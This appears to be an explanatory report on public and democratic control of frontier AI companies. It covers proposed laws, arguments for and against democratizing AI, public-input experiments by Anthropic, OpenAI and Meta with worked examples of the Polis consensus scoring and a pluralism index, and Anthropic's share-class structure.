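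A government takeover of a laboratory doesn't by itself put the laboratory under democratic control. Suppose one government takes over a laboratory under a law that the legislature must renew every two years, publishes the rules for using its models and lets opposition members inspect it. The public can then find out what the laboratory is doing and vote out the people responsible. Suppose another government takes over a laboratory by executive order and classifies everything the laboratory does. That laboratory is still at level 0, with a president in charge instead of a chief executive, and the danger of a coup may have grown. Ovadya and colleagues warn that both autocrats and elected politicians may try to entrench their own power.

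### Approval before release

A legislature exercises public governance when it requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. Voters elect the legislators, who give an agency the power to block a release. The public's influence is remote, since people vote every few years on many issues at once, but the agency's decision binds the company.

The United States had no such federal law in early December 2026. According to the news site Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

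The FRONTIER Act came from a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four cosponsors on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. As introduced, it required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. Trahan's later version adds more powers but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

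Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower proposal from Representative Ted Lieu to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

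These powers differ in when they apply. Under an approval rule, a company has to wait until the government approves. Under a power to block, the company can go ahead unless the government blocks it in time, so a slow agency helps the company. A shutdown order comes after the company has gone ahead, so it can't undo harm that has already happened.

Congress has also argued over whether a federal law should override state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful overall because of that override. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state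 AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three December proposals would displace stronger state laws. An override matters for concentration because, if a company then wins over the one federal regulator, no other American authority can step in.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Voters don't elect the Commission directly, but they do elect the European Parliament, which helped write the law and can dismiss the Commission.

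Many frontier AI rules require much less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication lets the public read and criticize these frameworks, but people share in the decision only if someone accountable to them can reject a company's framework.

### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes giving more people a direct part in more decisions about AI, for five reasons:

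- The call for participation has weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
- It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing forms of governance.
- Participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally myopic, so it produces popular oversights and new moral problems.
- It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that motivate it.

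Himmelreich would instead make the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) defends democratization against skeptics in general. It identifies eight common "traps", arguments against democratization that seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. It also accepts that democratization may have real drawbacks. Its conclusion is modest, since refuting eight bad arguments doesn't show that any particular form of participation works. Zimmermann's other work answers some of Himmelreich's points more directly.

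On legitimacy, Zimmermann argues in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI* (2026) that a small group holds the power, wealth and information while everybody bears the risks, and that this calls for a collective response. This argument is strong for the release of a dangerous model, because people such as hospital patients would bear the risk without having agreed to it, but weak for ordinary product choices. Himmelreich seems right that "more people in more decisions" is too broad a demand, but that objection doesn't rule out a demand limited to decisions that people can't opt out of.

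Whether a citizens' panel would be redundant depends on the country. A panel with the power to block models would partly duplicate the Commission in the EU, but there is much less to duplicate at the federal level in the United States. Congress could fill that gap with a better agency, as Himmelreich prefers. Lin has doubts about relying on Congress, because lawmakers struggle to keep up with the technology and research on American policy finds that it favors industry and people with the highest incomes over the working and middle classes. Those are good reasons to add other checks, but a panel would still need an agency to enforce its decisions.

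The time that public participation takes depends heavily on its form. Asking a million people to spend two hours each on a question takes two million hours. A randomly selected panel of 100 people who meet for 40 hours each takes 4,000 hours, and its members have time to learn about the subject. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* criticizes organizations for often sidelining participation by calling it too slow, complex or costly. Random selection answers much of the objection about cost, provided that the organizers pay people who would otherwise have to stay at work.

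Participants may also decide badly. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, concedes that democracies are slow, vulnerable to misinformation and sometimes dismissive of expertise, but replies that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. Zimmermann's proposal to strengthen the journalists and activists who inform the public is sensible. But Zimmermann mostly asserts that corporate control is worse, and a board may well make better technical decisions than a panel. A stronger argument for Zimmermann's view is that voters can remove a bad government but have no comparable way to remove a bad board.

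Himmelreich argues that voting is a poor remedy for algorithmic injustice because a majority can outvote the people a system harms. Lin says algorithmic injustice exists when AI, together with a society's norms and institutions, burdens large groups of people who don't deserve it and gives others unearned advantages. For example, one algorithm widely used in American hospitals gave Black patients fewer medical resources. This could happen without anyone intending it, because engineers used the data they had and doctors followed the algorithm's suggestions. Lin shares Himmelreich's worry but points out that it applies mainly to elections and the counting of preferences. In a deliberative forum, participants hear evidence and one another's reasons before they decide, and moderators can limit the influence of the most powerful speakers.

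Lin's reply answers only part of the objection. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative panel of 100 will have about five of its members, and the other 95 can still outvote them. Legal protection against discrimination protects such a group more reliably than good moderation does. Lin also asks who chooses the forum's questions and whether anyone will follow its recommendations. Without good answers, the forum may become what Lin calls "democracy washing", in which the label "democratic" hides a lack of change.

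Other skeptics say democratic control is impossible. Rehak calls it "illusory" for large language models in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. But the public can license technology it doesn't build, as it does with nuclear plants. Zimmermann considers such fatalism self-fulfilling and recommends starting with the contracts that governments sign. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir, under bland names such as HessenData in Hesse, with little public debate about whether citizens want it. A state parliament can refuse such a contract without having any control over Palantir's engineers.

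### Whether experts would decide better

A company that trains an AI system has to choose the rules the system should follow and get the system to follow them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the rules. They point out that training a model on human ratings doesn't answer this question, because a company can collect the ratings from either group.

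One argument for letting the public decide is that a large group is more likely to be right than a small one. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing the correct option, the chance that the majority is correct approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority of 101 voters is right 2% of the time. And if all 101 copy their opinion from the same news site, they are no more reliable than one person.

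The theorem applies to experts too. If eleven experts each have an 80% chance of being right, their majority has an almost 99% chance. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. This fits poorly with the usual reason for asking the public, which is that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right.

The other argument is about coercion. Suppose a person's AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer's rules forbid it. The developer has imposed its values on the user. Steingrüber and Baum say that for this argument to favor democracy over expert rule, its supporters have to show that such rules can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that expert rule couldn't avoid it.

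All four are open to challenge. If another assistant will buy the meat, or the user can easily go to a shop, nobody has coerced anyone. A democratic procedure needs rules, such as equal votes, and some people may reject them. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI system.

Experts could account for their own moral uncertainty. Suppose they give 60% weight to a moral view on which buying the meat scores 10 and 40% to one on which it scores −30, with refusing at 0 on both. The expected score of buying is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, so the assistant should refuse. A public divided 60 to 40 between the same two views would vote to buy. The experts' rule reflects how much is at stake under each view, but someone still has to choose the scores, and people who disagree about meat will probably disagree about the scores too.

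Steingrüber and Baum favor a mixture of expert judgment and public input, at least for some uses, with safeguards against AI monopolies. Their case against pure democracy is convincing for users who have a choice of systems. It is much weaker for people who bear the risks of a model they don't use, because switching to another assistant doesn't protect them. Experts are needed to estimate those risks, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a country should accept.

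### From public control to less concentration

Public governance would reduce the concentration of power if it let the public overrule the leading AI companies, because those companies would no longer hold unchecked power. This argument assumes that the public body's decisions are binding, that they apply to the leading developers, and that nobody has captured the body.

A legal power to block is effective only if the agency can use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the requirement in a proposed federal framework relying on CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. If five laboratories each released four models a year and one team needed six weeks to assess a model, the 20 assessments would take 120 team-weeks, and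 an agency with a single team would fall further behind every year. The institute also considers liability for severe harms essential, because it would create consequences for failing to meet the other duties.

The premise would be false if companies regularly released models before the agency had finished, or ignored its orders and paid a fine they could easily afford. A lack of blocked models is weaker evidence against it, because a company that expects a refusal may fix the problem first. Counting the changes companies make after an assessment, and the releases they delay or abandon, is a better measure.

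Whether a law reaches the leading developers depends on its thresholds. According to ArcaMax, the Great American AI Act would require safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A new laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing could train a frontier model without having to provide a safety framework. Rules on release also don't cover AI that a company uses only internally, and the most capable systems are used internally first. In the EU, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts companies' internal testing beyond the AI Act. A law doesn't reach all the leading developers if the most capable system in use, public or not, belongs to someone it doesn't cover.

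Capture is the hardest failure to detect, since an agency may approve everything either because it is captured or because every system meets its standards. The risk of capture depends partly on who does the testing. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom supports a competitive market of independent verifiers who answer for real-world results. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, strict ones may lose customers to lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier laboratories.

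A government agency has its own weakness, because a president may use it to punish disloyal companies and favor friendly ones. To check for both kinds of capture, a second team with no ties to the companies or the government could reassess a random sample of models without knowing the agency's verdicts. If the agency passed models that the second team failed, that would be evidence against the premise, especially if the models came from the companies with the best political connections.

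### The four questions for public governance

Public governance creates an authority that can act on whichever layer the law covers without the leading company's permission. It doesn't give anyone else the ability to train or run a model, and it may even reduce the number of developers if small companies can't afford to comply. That is a reason to base their exemptions on the capability of their models and not on revenue alone.

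A company can end a voluntary panel whenever it likes, but it can't repeal a law. It can still lobby for a weaker one, and a legislature can leave the law in place while cutting the budget of the agency that enforces it.

Public governance is best at blocking and reversing decisions, though even a strong regulator can't reverse all of them. For example, it can't recall published model weights, although it can order a hosted model off the market.

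A law can apply to each new model automatically, so it can remain effective as AI advances. It becomes less effective if testers fall behind the technology or if companies keep their best models for internal use. Public governance mainly reduces the political power of AI companies and has little effect on their wealth. It also gives the state new power, which is safe only as long as the public can vote the government out and the courts can overrule it.

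## Experiments in public input to AI decisions

Even if a law gives the public power over AI companies, millions of people still need a way to decide together what they want from an AI system. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have tested ways to do this. The experiments differ in who chose the question, how the organizers selected participants, and what the company or government did with the answers.

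### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers to a request and picks the one that better fits a principle, and further training makes such answers more likely. Anthropic's staff chose the original principles. The company's paper *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

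In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the recruitment. A survey company recruited people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. The organizers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

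Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organizers wrote 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add any. 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to do that. The decision was reasonable, but it shows that the organizers controlled what the public could ask for.

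### How Polis finds statements that both sides accept

Suppose six people vote on four rules for a chatbot.

| Voter | Follow every lawful request | Refuse offensive requests | Warn users about legal risks | Admit when it is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Ben | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Cal | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Dee | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
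| Eve | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Fay | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

The software first turns the votes into numbers, such as 1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree", so Ann's votes become (1, −1, 1, 1). A method called principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these rows vary most and uses them to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together.

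Next, the software sorts the people on the map into groups by k-means clustering. It assigns each person to the nearest group center, recalculates the centers, and repeats until nobody changes groups. Here Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee form group A, and Eve and Fay form group B. Members of the same group disagree on at most one rule, and people in different groups disagree on at least two.

The last step gives each statement a score called its group-aware consensus. This is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with the statement, multiplied by the corresponding chance for every other group. The table uses the simple share of "agree" votes in each group as the estimate.

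| Rule | Everyone | Group A | Group B | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every lawful request | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuse offensive requests | 33% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Warn users about legal risks | 83% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Admit when it is unsure | 83% | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |

The last two rules have equal support overall, but half of group B rejects the warning about legal risks. In Anthropic's experiment, the effective cutoff was 0.723, so the rule about admitting uncertainty would have entered the constitution and the rule about legal risks would not. That number came from a target length rather than from any theory of consent. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a document of similar length.

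Real vote tables are mostly empty. Anthropic's participants cast about 38 votes each, so on average they voted on at most one in seven of the 275 statements. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that the software must therefore choose which statements to show to whom. Polis chooses each person's statements partly at random and shows higher-ranked statements more often. Grossi notes that researchers have barely studied which algorithms a democratic process should use for this.

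*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern the model. This is only partly right, because Polis divided the voters into groups of 708 and 386 people, and the larger group couldn't get a statement approved alone. But the score protects only groups big enough to form a cluster. Deaf people, for instance, would probably be scattered across both groups, and their objections would hardly affect either group's average.

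The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 90% of every group agrees with a statement, the statement scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so it would pass a cutoff of 0.723 in the first case but not the second.

Participants also judged each rule separately. They could support both honesty and kindness without deciding what the chatbot should do when the two conflict. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts.

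### What the votes changed

The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and described what the AI should do more often than what it should avoid.

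Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

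The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The improvement was especially large for disability. The model was also more willing to answer controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

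Public input therefore reduced one kind of bias without reducing ability, and may have made the model slightly less harmless. The test scores don't support the stronger claim of a speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, who says that the constitution by Anthropic's top researchers "pales in comparison" with the people's version.

It is also unclear which principles caused the difference, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles.

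The public constitution had little effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from it to train a deployed model. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as Anthropic's own vision for Claude's values and behavior. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside Anthropic, as well as several Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, one of its writers and an Anthropic employee, describes the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

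In March 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI (Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*). They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The study had about 80 times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, but all of them were Claude users, and Anthropic asked about their experiences rather than having them vote on rules.

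### OpenAI and the Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI announced a grant program for "democratic inputs to AI", which gave ten outside teams about $1 million in total to design experiments. The teams produced methods for consulting people. In January 2024 OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work, according to CryptoRank's *OpenAI establishes Collective Alignment team to harness public insights for AI development*.

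The team's later work concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment*, from August 2025, describes a fuller consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

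OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for places where its rankings differed from the participants'.

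On average, people agreed with the AI ranker about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranker on human preference data. This training may partly explain the agreement, so the 80% could overstate how well the Model Spec itself matches people's views.

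OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and kept the changes that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

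OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the preferences that OpenAI did not adopt concerned tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI also said it would be less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

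In January 2026, the follow-up project *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written for 986 requests. It also included a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria let outsiders see why people preferred an answer, but Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

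According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems found internally, changes in company policy, and new products and capabilities.

### Forums, assemblies and dialogues

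Meta's Community Forums require participants to talk to each other, unlike voting on statements or ranking answers. Meta runs them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the 2023 forum on generative AI, which asked how chatbots should advise people and interact with them. Meta chose the subject, and the results only informed its decisions.

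Members of Taiwan's online assembly on AI-enabled fraud, held shortly before the country's new law, also talked to each other. The government invited people by text message in March 2024, and about 450 discussed the problem in small groups. They supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses from fraudulent advertisements. Tang credits the public with drawing the red line, but the government already wanted to act on fraud, so it is hard to tell how much the assembly changed the law. The law restricts platforms that carry advertisements, not companies that train AI models.

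The Collective Intelligence Project has also run a series of Global Dialogues, online consultations each with roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Because the project chooses the questions itself, it can ask about topics a developer might prefer to avoid. But for the same reason, no developer has agreed in advance to follow the answers.

In May 2026, California opened its Engaged California program to every resident, and in October it published participants' priorities for AI. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will help guide policy. Because enrollment was open, people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to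 join.

Snohomish County, Washington, selected 40 residents at random and asked them how its government should use AI. They met over three weekends and spent a total of more than 1,000 hours on the question, or about 25 hours each. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members because facilitators, venues and payments are expensive. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) describe the usual choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many", and argue that AI could make large discussions affordable by translating, summarizing and moderating them. They also warn that AI-written summaries often underrepresent minority views.

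| Experiment | Who chose the question | Participants | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 US adults, matched to the population | Wrote rules and voted on them | A research model, and one clause in a deployed model |
| Meta's generative AI forum, 2023 | Meta | About 1,500, from samples in four countries | Discussed, with surveys before and after | Advice to Meta |
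| Taiwan's fraud assembly, 2024 | The government | About 450, invited by text message | Discussed in small groups | A law on online fraud |
| Model Spec consultation, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 recruits in 19 countries | Ranked answers | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Global Dialogues | The Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 per round, from dozens of countries | Answered questions online | Published opinion data |
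| Engaged California, 2026 | The state | Any resident who joined | Gave views online | Advice on state policy |
| Snohomish County assembly | The county | 40 residents, selected at random | Deliberated for three weekends | 35 recommendations to the county |

### Measuring an experiment

A simple measure of representativeness compares each category's share of the participants with its share of the population:

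representation gap = ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring signs)

A gap of 0 means a perfect match. About 33% of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The other 67% lived in countries with the remaining 96%, so the gap is ½ × (29 + 29), or 29 percentage points. The gap reflects only the categories that the analyst includes. Anthropic's sample could have a gap near 0 for age and income and still leave out everyone who had never heard of generative AI.

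Measuring how discussion changes opinions requires surveying participants before and after it, along with a comparison group that didn't take part. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the comparison group, perhaps because of something in the news. The discussion then accounts for about 10 points of the participants' 15-point rise. Enríquez and colleagues report that people in deliberative forums consistently learn about the subject and revise their views. Nobody can calculate the effect of discussion for Collective Constitutional AI or the Model Spec consultation, because neither asked people the same questions before and after a discussion.

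The share of recommendations adopted is easy to confuse with the share of proposals an assembly approved. Snohomish County's assembly approved 35 of 50 proposals, or 70%. The county's adoption rate would be the share of those 35 that it put into practice.

Even an accurate adoption rate can overstate the public's influence. If a company accepts nine recommendations that it had already planned to follow and rejects the only one it disliked, its adoption rate is 90% even though the public changed none of its decisions. About half of the ideas in the public constitution were already in Anthropic's own. A better measure is the adoption rate among recommendations that conflicted with the organizer's existing plans. For this to work, the organizer would have to publish its plans before asking the public.

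The record of each experiment should also include whether the organizer had to follow the result, who could end the process, and whether the change lasted into later models. In every company experiment here, the company running it (Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta) could ignore the results or stop asking. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a change lasted. A researcher can compare old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, but a sentence may stay in the document after the models have stopped following it, or be removed because newer models behave the same way without it.

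### The AI Pluralism Index

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes the AI Pluralism Index, a score for how much the people affected by AI can shape it. The index has four equally weighted parts: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Each part contains indicators, such as whether a developer holds public consultations and publishes what it did with each proposal.

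Most indicators score 0 for no evidence, 0.5 for partial evidence and 1 for verified strong practice. A consultation limited to one country can earn only 0.5. For counts, such as the number of consultations *c*, the formula is:

score = log(1 + *c*) / log(1 + *r*), up to a maximum of 1

The reference value *r* is the 95th percentile among the developers. If *r* is 15, a developer with three consultations scores log 4 / log 16, or 0.5. A developer therefore can't raise its score much by holding dozens of small consultations.

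There is often no public evidence either way on an indicator, so the index calculates three scores. Suppose coders find evidence on four of the ten indicators in one part, and score them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The known-only score is their average, 0.5. For the evidence score, the six unknowns count as 0, which gives 2/10, or 0.2. For the optimistic score, they count as 1, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. Coverage, the share of indicators with evidence, is 40%.

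Mushkani's pilot used evidence available by the end of September 2025 and gives these known-only scores:

| Developer | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | About 40% |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | About 28% |
| Stability AI, Mistral AI, Google DeepMind | 0.15–0.17 | |
| BigScience, EleutherAI, UNICEF Office of Innovation, Climate TRACE, Meta, Alibaba Cloud | About 0.14 | |
| VinAI | 0.12 | |

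Coverage ranged from about 15% to 40% across developers, with a median near 18%. Coverage this low makes the ranking very uncertain. If coverage was the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot can't show that OpenAI is more pluralistic than Anthropic.

The index also seems to miss some real participation. BigScience, the volunteer project behind BLOOM, scored about the same as Meta and Alibaba. Mushkani acknowledges that the index underrepresents community projects that have ended or don't offer an ongoing service, and plans a separate register for them.

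The index gives credit only for practices that developers document in public. This is reasonable because outsiders can check published documents but not private assurances. But this rule favors companies with staff to write documents, especially in English. A company could also raise its score by publishing policies it doesn't follow. Mushkani tries to limit this by requiring dates, giving more credit for independent audits, and letting anyone challenge a score.

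A developer can score well without giving up any power, which is a bigger problem for judging concentration. A consultation counts as complete if the developer publishes a reasoned rejection, so a company could earn full credit by rejecting every proposal and explaining why. Participation is also only a quarter of the total, so a company with perfect transparency, inclusivity and accountability but no public participation would score 0.75, more than twice OpenAI's score. The index would be more useful for this purpose if it separately reported how many decisions the public could make or block.

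### Whether any experiment took a decision away from a developer

None of the company experiments gave the public binding power. The companies chose the questions, interpreted the answers and kept the final say. Anthropic came close to giving the public more power, because its participants produced rules that it could train on almost directly. Ovadya and colleagues point out that the process would have given the public more power if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, rewrite and accept or reject the results. Committing to adopt the results would have made the process binding.

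OpenAI gives a serious reason for keeping control. Its participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. If OpenAI had been required to follow their preferences, it might have caused harm that none of them wanted. But OpenAI chose to have participants judge single conversations, and a panel with several days to deliberate could have weighed that danger.

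Taiwan's assembly is the best example of public input that ended in a binding rule. The legislature made the rule, though, and could have ignored the assembly.

Some campaigners don't want companies to choose which questions the public is asked. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with its own white paper, wants citizen deliberation at the center of international AI governance. An independent assembly could consider whether a company should build a system at all, a question that none of the company experiments described here put to the public. Like any citizens' panel, it would still need a government to enforce its decision.

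A developer could start with a much smaller commitment. It could promise to follow a public panel's rules on political persuasion for two years, say in advance who may declare a rule infeasible, and publish tests of whether each new model follows them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made no such promise in any of these experiments.

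## Distributed ownership of returns

A person can own part of an AI company without having any say in what it does, or control it while owning very little. If many people had a claim on AI companies' earnings, the rights attached to that claim would determine whether it gave them any power.

### Money and votes

Cash-flow rights are a claim on a company's profits or value. The holder gets part of any dividend and part of the price if somebody buys the company. Control rights are the power to make or block company decisions, vote on them, or appoint the people who make them. An ordinary share carries both, so a person with 3% of the shares gets 3% of the dividends and casts 3% of the votes. A company can separate the two by issuing different classes of shares.

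Anthropic separated them almost completely when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, sets out five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
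| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's business partners include Amazon and Google (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Together they own about 9% of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. They would still cast 50.1% of the votes, because the single Class F share keeps its voting power however few other shares they own.

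Such structures have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with two or more classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors therefore have little financial reason to insist on voting rights.

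### When 49% of the votes is worth nothing

The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by how often they are decisive. A voter is decisive in a group that has enough votes to win but would lose without that voter. The index is the number of groups in which the voter is decisive, divided by the total of these counts for all voters.

Suppose one shareholder has 51% of the votes, another has 49%, and a simple majority wins. The winning groups are the first shareholder alone and the two together. The first shareholder is decisive in both groups and the second in neither, so the first has 100% of the power and the second has none, just as it would with 1% of the votes.

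If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them form a majority, and each is decisive in two of the three winning pairs. All three together also win, but nobody is decisive in that group. Each shareholder therefore has a third of the power, even the one with 2%. Power also depends on the voting rule. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the shareholder with 49% in the first example could block any decision and would have half the power.

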